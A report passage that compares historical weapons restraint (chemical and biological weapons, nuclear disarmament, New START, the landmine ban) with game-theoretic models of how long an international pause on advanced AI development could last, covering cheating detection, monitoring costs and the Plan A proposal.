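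Forgotten cases distort the count in the other direction. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because history books cover new weapons that spread despite a treaty, while a proposal that a committee rejected may survive only in a footnote, if at all. Hindsight makes this worse, because an abandoned technology tends to look as though it would never have worked. Sometimes that is true, and cancelling it gave up nothing of value. To identify those cases, a historian needs to know what the people who cancelled the technology believed at the time, but often the only record is a budget decision.

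The more serious bias is toward technologies that a country could safely do without. These will make up most of the lists if threatened governments tend to adopt early, as Milner and Solstad's results suggest. Adding more cases like hovertrains and GM maize would not correct this, because none of them would show what happens when a country refuses a technology that its rivals could use to defeat it.

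## Weapons given up by choice or treaty

A country that gives up a weapon while its rival keeps one takes a more obvious risk than a country that gives up nuclear power or genetically modified maize. Governments have occasionally done it anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call arms control the exception among states, because it requires trust and states most need arms control when they trust each other least. They examined why some attempts held and others did not, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties.

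### Military value and horror

In their account, a ban has to be both desirable and feasible. A state deciding whether it wants a ban weighs the weapon's military value, which matters most, against how horrible the weapon seems because of the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the arms race it might start. Feasibility depends on how clearly states have defined what they are giving up, whether armies can obey the rule during a war, whether each side can tell if the other is obeying, and how many states have to take part.

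Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, but nine states have nuclear weapons, even though these are more horrific. Chemical weapons were easier to give up because they are less decisive in war. Gas does help an army, if only by forcing the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, look around and aim. But it rarely wins a war, and the enemy can reply with gas of its own. Nuclear weapons can decide a war, so the states that have them are very reluctant to give them up.

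The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held well since states agreed to it in 1995. Armies lose little by obeying it, because they may still use lasers that dazzle the enemy temporarily, and the line between the two is fairly clear. Attempts to keep bombers away from cities failed. Germany held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War, but its aircraft hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated in kind, and the restraint ended. Such accidental violations are much less likely when a rule bans any use of a weapon than when it only limits the targets.

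Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime far more than law does. In World War II, Germany never used gas in combat against powers that could retaliate with it, though it murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, according to an excerpt from Scharre's book *Army of None* in AI Safety Fundamentals' compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. This should worry a country that gives up a weapon its rivals keep. The countries safest from gas had mostly kept their own, so their safety is poor evidence about what happens to a country that destroys its stock.

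The theory explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because people often learn a weapon's military value only after a ban has succeeded or failed. Some of the case histories are also unreliable. Scharre and Lamberth follow Perrin's account in counting Tokugawa Japan among the most successful weapons restrictions ever, but Japan kept its guns.

### Nuclear weapons given up alone

In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. More than sixty years later only nine have them, although many more could build them. One reason is that Japan and most members of NATO rely on American weapons instead of building their own. Four countries have disposed of every nuclear weapon on their soil. South Africa had made its own, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

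South Africa's white-minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs and had begun a seventh before it stopped. It had full control of them because its own engineers had enriched the uranium and designed the devices. The government had feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, especially the Cuban troops in Angola, and it had no reliable ally because apartheid had isolated it. By the end of the 1980s, the Cubans had agreed to withdraw and the Soviet Union was too weak to intervene. President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle the bombs, and in 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. De Klerk revealed the programme to the public in 1993, and international inspectors checked its records and remains.

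Nobody attacked South Africa after it gave up its nuclear weapons, but it no longer needed them. It was still the strongest military power in its region, and none of its neighbours had the bomb, so disarming did not put it behind a rival. De Klerk's government also expected to share or lose power soon, and some analysts suspect it did not want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons.

Ukraine gave up far more weapons but had never been able to fire them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers were in Ukraine, along with many short-range weapons that went to Russia within months. This was nominally the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system, but Ukraine could obstruct a launch because it had the silos and the bombers, and many of the troops around them had sworn loyalty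 to the new state.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. They agreed to go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and American money, and the last warheads left the country in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

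Scholars still disagree about whether the weapons could have prevented this. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them, because its army could not hold off Russia's and no one else would defend it. Steven Miller replied in the same journal that a Ukrainian arsenal would be more likely to cause a crisis with Russia than to prevent one. The disagreement is partly about what Ukraine could have built. Its engineers had designed and produced Soviet missiles, so they might in time have replaced Moscow's controls with their own. But Ukraine had no plant for making warheads, its existing warheads were ageing, and its economy was collapsing. Russia might have attacked before the work was finished, and the United States wanted the weapons gone.

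They also disagree about what a working arsenal would have deterred. No country has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state outright, but nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from invading Britain's Falkland Islands in 1982 or Ukrainian troops from entering Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A nuclear-armed Ukraine might well have deterred the march on Kyiv but still lost Crimea, which Russian soldiers without insignia took almost without firing a shot.

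Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their Soviet warheads, but Russia has invaded neither. Giving up the weapons was evidently not enough to cause a war. Russia also had to want something from Ukraine that it could not get without one.

Libya never had a nuclear bomb, but it had bought equipment for enriching uranium, much of it unused. In December 2003 it agreed to give up its weapons programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Libya was years away from a usable bomb in 2003, so it is hard to know whether it would have had one by 2011. Still, rulers deciding whether to disarm will consider what happened to Gaddafi as well as to his country.

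### Germs and gas

The boldest plan for joint renunciation dates from 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned every uranium mine and produced all the material that could be used in a bomb. The plan had wide support for a while, even among sceptics, because people had just seen what the weapon did to two cities. But the United States wanted controls in place before it destroyed its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

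Biological weapons were easier to ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, forbids members to develop, make or keep them. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could each veto any action.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation set up soon after the signing, posed as a civilian drug developer while it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the West learned how large the programme was only when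 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

For almost two decades, the United States went without biological weapons while the Soviet Union, its main rival, secretly kept them. This was an unplanned test of unilateral restraint, and the United States lost no territory or independence. Its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack as well as a nuclear one. Germs are also slow, hard to aim, and may infect the side that releases them. The Soviet Union could not use its secret arsenal to intimidate anyone without admitting that it had one.

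The same things help explain why the convention survived. The countries that suspected cheating had little reason to cheat in response, since biological weapons would have added little to what they already had. When the proof came, the Soviet government was collapsing, and its successor promised to end the programme. The American government still doubts that Russia did. The convention has more than 180 members, and Scharre and Lamberth count the ban as largely successful, with some violators. But they define success as restraint in states' behaviour, and by that standard the ban failed for years to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most.

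Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and could expose commercial and defence secrets. A vaccine factory can also make germs for weapons, so an inspector may find nothing suspicious in a plant that could switch to making them within weeks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who visit declared weapons sites and chemical plants. They watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Some members still cheated. Syria joined in 2013, handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Britain accused Russia of using another nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Inspectors could not prevent either attack, but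 they make it much harder to hide a programme as large as Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it would have to avoid the plants they visit.

Countries can check compliance without formal inspections. American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s relied on satellites to count each other's missiles, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no provision for checking, perhaps because spies and diplomats would easily notice a battleship under construction. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states need to be able to see whether a rival is complying, by whatever means. Inspectors are usually needed for weapons that a country can develop in secret.

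### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It took effect in 2011, and the two governments extended it once, for five years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, as the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) recounts.

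In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Russia then said it would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. The American government wants a wider agreement. In an Arms Control Association statement, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, Kimball (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as ruling out any real arms control "that doesn’t include China". Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, also think a pact between two countries is no longer enough, because China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035. China has long said that the two larger nuclear powers should make deep cuts first.

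By late September a Kremlin spokesman was saying that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, and Xi Jinping left out China's usual demand for American and Russian cuts (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Their declaration had no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump said of nuclear weapons, "It’s not an easy thing to do – give them up."

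*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, that each of the three pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers.

| Country | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | Warheads in stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 (2022) | 3,748 (2023) |
| Russia | 540 (2022) | About 4,600 |
| China | About 492 (2025) | More than 600 |

No country would have to scrap anything, and satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers without inspectors. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so China could keep adding them, as Lewis acknowledges. The American and Russian launcher figures also date from September 2022, when the two governments last exchanged them. Both countries may well still be keeping to the limits, but each now has less evidence that the other is.

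### The return of the landmine

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines, which kill and maim civilians long after a war ends. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Any neighbour of Russia that joined gave up a weapon that its most likely enemy kept. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined, and all five have now left. Poland was the last, and its withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

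Finland joined the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and destroyed about a million mines. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) report *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") attributes Finland's later decision to leave the ban partly to politics in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy, but mainly to what Finns had learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine. Finland now plans to buy a million new mines for about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), and to start making mines at home again, as Newdick reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026).

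Finland is an example of late adoption. Members can leave the mine-ban treaty on six months' notice, and Finland gave notice in July 2025. It expects to have mines fully in service by the end of 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). If it keeps to that schedule, bringing back a simple, cheap weapon that its army already understood will have taken about two and a half years. Russia has not attacked Finland so far. The change has also caused problems with Sweden, a friendly country that still belongs to the treaty and interprets it strictly. Swedish soldiers may not be able to plan or fight alongside Finns who use mines.

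Ukraine waited too long to leave the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends. Ukraine has instead declared that it is suspending the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say it has no right to do. An AI treaty with a similar rule would be hard to leave on impulse, but a country would also have to decide to leave before it was certain that it needed to.

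About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and most of them have no hostile neighbour with a large army. The ban failed on the border where mines seemed most useful. Mines and other explosives left by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production.

### How long restraint lasts

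Countries have gone without certain weapons for decades when those weapons would have added little to their security or when an ally's weapons protected them. But an ally's protection is not always enough. Finland gave up landmines when it belonged to no alliance, and decided to take them back two years after joining NATO. The threat from neighboring Russia, which was at war in Ukraine, mattered more than NATO's guarantee.

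Rivals who give up a weapon they both want need to catch cheating in time to respond, and how much time they have depends on the weapon. If Russia secretly loaded extra warheads onto its missiles and the United States found out a year late, the United States could still destroy Russia. A secret one-year lead in AI might be much harder to overcome. A secret programme that lasted as long as the Soviet biological weapons programme would outlast a ten-year pause.

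Well-armed rivals have kept some agreements for longer than ten years. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships from the early 1920s until the end of 1936, and New START lasted 15 years, though its inspections stopped after nine. A ten-year mutual pause on AI would not be unusually long by this standard. But these examples include only agreements that governments managed to reach, and the treaties limited how many weapons each side could keep without requiring any side to stop improving them altogether.

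AI would also be harder to define. Scharre and Lamberth compare promising "no AI" in the military to promising "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have said whether that promise covered a civilian railway that might carry troops. They think states could agree on narrower limits, such as a ban on one kind of armed drone. A ban on superintelligence is narrower than "no AI", but people would still have to agree on which systems count, and someone could change the software soon after an inspector leaves.

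The comparison with AI is weakest on economics, because weapons do not raise a country's output. South Africa saved money when it scrapped its bombs, while a country that gave up advanced AI would lose income every year. AI also already helps to build better AI, whereas a warhead does not help anyone build the next one, so a rival that keeps its arsenal does not automatically pull further ahead. According to an excerpt collected by AI Safety Fundamentals, nuclear weapons stop gaining much value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and AI has no obvious point of this kind. The United States can tolerate a Russian stockpile with about 850 more warheads than its own, but it might find it much harder to tolerate a rival whose AI was several years ahead.

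## Models of whether an AI pause would hold

Many AI researchers think superintelligence could wipe out the country that built it along with everyone else. Farming posed no such danger to bands that took it up while their neighbours foraged. Among the technologies that societies have refused or banned, nuclear weapons come closest, but a country can own them without using them. In 2026 several theorists tried to work out how this shared danger changes the incentives to race, and how long an agreement to stop could last.

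### When the winner can lose too

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it reaches superintelligence first, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. A state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety. It can still reach superintelligence first, so a "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a halt.

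Four quantities determine what each state does:

- The capability gap is how far ahead the frontrunner is, which sets its chance of winning when both states do the same thing.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 losing safely is as good as winning safely.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Both states pay it, whichever of them lost control.
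- Technological uncertainty is, in effect, how much luck decides the race. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by sprinting.

A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where *s* is the state's own level of safety and *t* is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and luck matters little (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model). A state that races while its rival pauses then wins 82 percent of the time. The table shows one state's payoff under the formula, on a scale where a safe win is worth 100.

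| What the two states do | Losing control costs nothing extra (C = 0) | It costs 4 times a safe win | It costs 10 times a safe win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 69 | 20 | −53 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 18 | −31 | −104 |
| Both race | 43 | −18 | −108 |

With no extra penalty, the two states face the same prisoner's dilemma as Rowthorn and Seabright's early farmers. Both race, even though each then gets 43 instead of the 50 it would get if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption.

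When losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good, a state does better to race if its rival races and to pause if its rival pauses, because racing against a paused rival would cut its payoff from 50 to 20. Both states would like to pause, and each will if it trusts the other to do so. The paper calls this situation trust. When losing control is ten times as bad, a state does better to pause whatever its rival does, which the paper calls safe harmony.

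For two equal states, trust begins when the harm from a disaster is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and safe harmony begins at about 8.9 times. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's gains, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. These figures assume a 15 percent risk of disaster, which Roussel and colleagues derive from surveys of experts. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and at that risk trust begins at 2.9 instead of 1.6.

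In the remaining situation, called subversion, only the laggard races. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner could restore its 88 percent by racing too, but it prefers a 62 percent chance of winning safely. Critics of a one-sided pause fear roughly this outcome, though here the frontrunner accepts it knowingly.

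The risk of a shared catastrophe makes racing less tempting, but it also makes pausing alone less safe. Foragers who held out against farming had only their neighbours' strength to worry about, and a band far from good wheat land could hope that farmers would leave it in peace. A country that gives up AI would face its rivals' strength and would also suffer if one of them lost control of the technology, which is why pausing alone drops from 18 to −31 in the table.

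### The less worried government

Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI to be, which may differ from how dangerous it is. Roussel and colleagues argue that official and public concern has grown since 2023. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the institutes that Britain and the United States set up to study AI safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. Official concern can also fade. President Biden's 2023 order, which they also cite, made developers share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

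In the model, both states agree on the cost. If they disagree, the less worried one largely determines the outcome. For example, if one of two equally capable states puts the cost at 10 and the other puts it at 1, the first pauses no matter what and the second races. Convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would therefore do little to bring about a joint pause.

Exaggerated fears could support a pause just as well as accurate ones, at least until someone corrected them. Two governments that underestimated the danger would race even if a pause would benefit both.

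### Cheating that nobody sees for a while

In the previous model, both states choose once, and neither can react to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two AI companies adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while neither company's AI is ahead of safety research. If either company gets ahead, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Instead of racing, the companies can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

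If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, each prefers pacing, and a race cannot last. At levels in between, either racing or pacing can last, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that keeps pace with the research gives up less growth.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies usually have models in-house that the public has not seen. Suppose rivals learn what a company has built only when it releases the model six months later, and that companies keeping pace with safety research move at half of top speed. A company that secretly switches to full speed will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rivals find out. A rival can then switch to full speed too, but both now move at the same speed, so the first company keeps its lead until a disaster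 happens.

In a calculation with their formula, whether cheating pays depends on how quickly the rival notices. The calculation uses the profit and discount rates from one of their examples and assumes a constant danger whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Allowing for the chance of disaster, pacing is worth 0.400 times its initial profit to each company. Cheating is worth 0.345 times initial profit if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if the rival never notices. It becomes worth more than pacing when the rival takes longer to notice than about the time a company at full speed would need to triple its profits.

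Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. If the danger is great enough, however, pacing can survive any delay in detecting cheating, because a company that cheated would risk too much of its own profits even if it went undetected.

### Fear of the country that wins

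A country leading in AI also has to consider what its rivals might do before it wins. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if other governments believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. If they thought it would use that advantage to end their independence, they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Such an advantage may be impossible, since the United States would need to protect itself from nuclear retaliation, but belief in it would be enough to cause a war.

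"Restraint" has a different meaning in this proposal than in the rest of this report. The United States would go on building AI but show convincingly that it would not use it to threaten another country's survival. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. More speculative measures would make an attack on another country's independence difficult or impossible.

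The gains from breaking a promise of this kind could be so large that no ordinary loss of reputation would outweigh them. An aggressive government might behave well until it had its advantage, and a peaceful one could change its mind or lose an election.

But the promise can prevent a war without being completely convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival rates the harm from a preventive war at 30 and the harm from losing its independence at 100. It would attack if it put the chance of losing its independence above 30 percent. An American policy that lowered the rival's estimate from 40 to 25 percent would prevent the war, even though the rival would still be worried. Patell and Guest think rivals are likely to be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and what it would do with it. They think this uncertainty makes restraint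 more workable.

A country that had given up AI might have to rely on such a promise from a country that had not. It would then depend on the stronger country's goodwill, as the Amish and the Sentinelese do. But unlike them, it might have nuclear weapons, which would give the stronger country more reason to keep its promise.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

None of these models gives a date, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models, in months, the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader covers this period in 18 months at full speed, and a follower starts six months behind.

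The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The number δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up.

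In a simplified version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If the follower is 100 points and six months behind but keeping pace with the leader, it advances about 16.7 points a month. This example assumes that 13.3 of those points come from diffusion, or copying the leader, and 3.4 from the follower's own research. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 69 points of the gap in the first six months but needs another six to close the remaining 31, because it has less left to copy.

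The general formula for the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. In the example *u* is 3.9 and δ is 13.3 percent a month, so *T* is 12 months. If the follower had relied entirely on its own research, it would have caught up in six.

The 12 months is an assumption, however, based on the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the follower would be four to eight months behind and need about a year to catch up. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, so Gan worked backwards from these numbers to estimate it. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the simplified version, the share would have to be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

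On these assumptions, a leader can slow down a great deal without losing its lead. At full speed, it uses half its computing power to make AI more capable. It could cut that share to 0.85 percent and still finish just ahead of the follower, after about 47 months. But it would have almost no time left to respond if anything went wrong, and the follower's AI would pose a danger throughout.

A slowdown by the leader can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how the leader slows down. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race. This figure is illustrative and rests on another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If a rule instead caps the monthly risk from the leader's AI, the chance rises to 97 percent, because the cap hardly slows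 the leader until its AI is already very powerful, and the delay then lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

### A response window that shrinks while everyone complies

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. In Gan's simulations, a joint pause of 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, a pause of 24 months cuts it to 7 percent, and a pause of 36 months cuts it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI, which would be very difficult. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent in a race.

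Even under an agreement to pause, a follower may be tempted to cheat. If it secretly resumes development, it can overtake the halted leader unless the leader finds out and restarts in time. The leader therefore has to detect the cheating within a window equal to the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time.

This window shrinks even if nobody cheats. Both countries have stopped using their computers to advance AI, but they keep building more of them to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. Since four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, the potential speed of research doubles every year. A secret project launched in the second year would therefore need less time to make the same progress as one launched on the first day.

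To find out when this ends the agreement, Gan gives each government a payoff for every outcome. If both comply, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. If one cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both would race.

Inspections can change that if they are likely enough to catch a cheat in time. A country caught within the response window gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race is on. With a 32 percent chance of that, cheating is worth

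0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than complying. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. Monitoring costs money, and no country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement instead of a race. At the assumed price, that budget is enough only while the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months since the pause began | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Does it beat racing (1.0)? |
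|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. The leader's apparent lead is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only that lead would not notice the problem.

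Even before month 18.9, the agreement depends on deterring countries from cheating. A country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. To keep that chance below 10 percent, governments would need about three and a half times as much monitoring at the start as they are willing to pay for. Racing also remains stable in the model even with inspectors, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will want to cheat too.

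### What moves the date

The limit of 18.9 months depends heavily on the details.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
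| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55 percent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost lets the agreement last until month 31.8 of the proposed 36-month pause. With only 4.2 months left, a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Doubling the cost would require a window of almost 14 months, longer than the 12 months the countries start with.

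Safety research makes the agreement more valuable. The follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires it to match the leader, the simulated risk during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk assumed for a joint pause in the game, which raises the payoff from complying from 2.5 to 2.6. This slightly reduces the gain from cheating and leaves slightly more to spend on monitoring. Together these effects add more than six months.

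The leader can also slow the follower. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as export controls on chips might do, adds only 1.3 months.

The more equal the rivals, the sooner one could overtake the other by cheating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If two countries were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the country that made it ahead, so an agreement could last only if a small lead did little harm. The agreement would hold until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate the other, but it could never begin if a six-month lead was enough.

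### The five years in Plan A

The most detailed public proposal calls for a pause much longer than 18.9 months. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its computing power and lets others see its research, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

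Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times Gan's limit, but computing power grows more slowly during the pause than in Gan's example, where it quadruples every year. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, quotes a supplement to the plan in which computing power grows by roughly 25 to 100 percent a year after 2034. With growth of about 60 percent a year, Gan's equations would give a limit of around four or five years, close to the length of the planned pause.

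Other parts of Plan A would bring the limit forward again. Under the plan, research becomes public and China goes from about a tenth of America's computing power to more than half, so the rivals become much more alike. The pause also comes when AI is already as good as top human experts, and a secret project starting with such AI could advance much faster than one starting from the level in Gan's example.

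Plan A argues that computing power should grow because it is a safer way to improve AI than new algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a Plan A co-author, explains that inspectors can monitor chips, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra computing power would also let developers use less efficient but safer methods, such as models that reason in readable text. The drawback is that a race would be far more dangerous if the agreement broke down.

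Forethought notes that total computing power in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled surge in AI progress five times as fast. A surge that would once have taken a year might therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A response window measured in months would not help against a surge that fast.

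Plan A proposes putting each country's new data centres where its rival can easily reach them. American ones would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, and if either country broke the agreement, both would lose their data centres there. Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect cheating within days, that the other side could destroy the data centres quickly enough, or that it would choose to. If China caught the United States cheating, punishing it would mean sacrificing most of China's own computing power, and probably its chip factories and robots as well.

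Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only as computing power grows, so this would largely stop it from shrinking. But improvements in software would be more likely to leak to secret projects, so Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

Openness involves a similar trade-off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies cheat less if they can see each other's work, but published research also helps a secret project catch up. The Plan A essay estimates that covert projects could use 38 percent of all progress if companies published their training code and algorithms, and 7 percent if they kept them as secret as possible. A colleague of its author thinks a Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. Even a share that small could matter, since the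 follower in Gan's example does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow, and learns the rest from the leader.

Plan A does not treat its agreement as secure. In an essay, one co-author estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, a slowdown has about a 71 percent chance of lasting five years without either happening. The essay also estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project would overtake the agreement or be on course to do so. It adds that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly managed could be worse than none, because it would use up political support and leave more chips for the race that followed.

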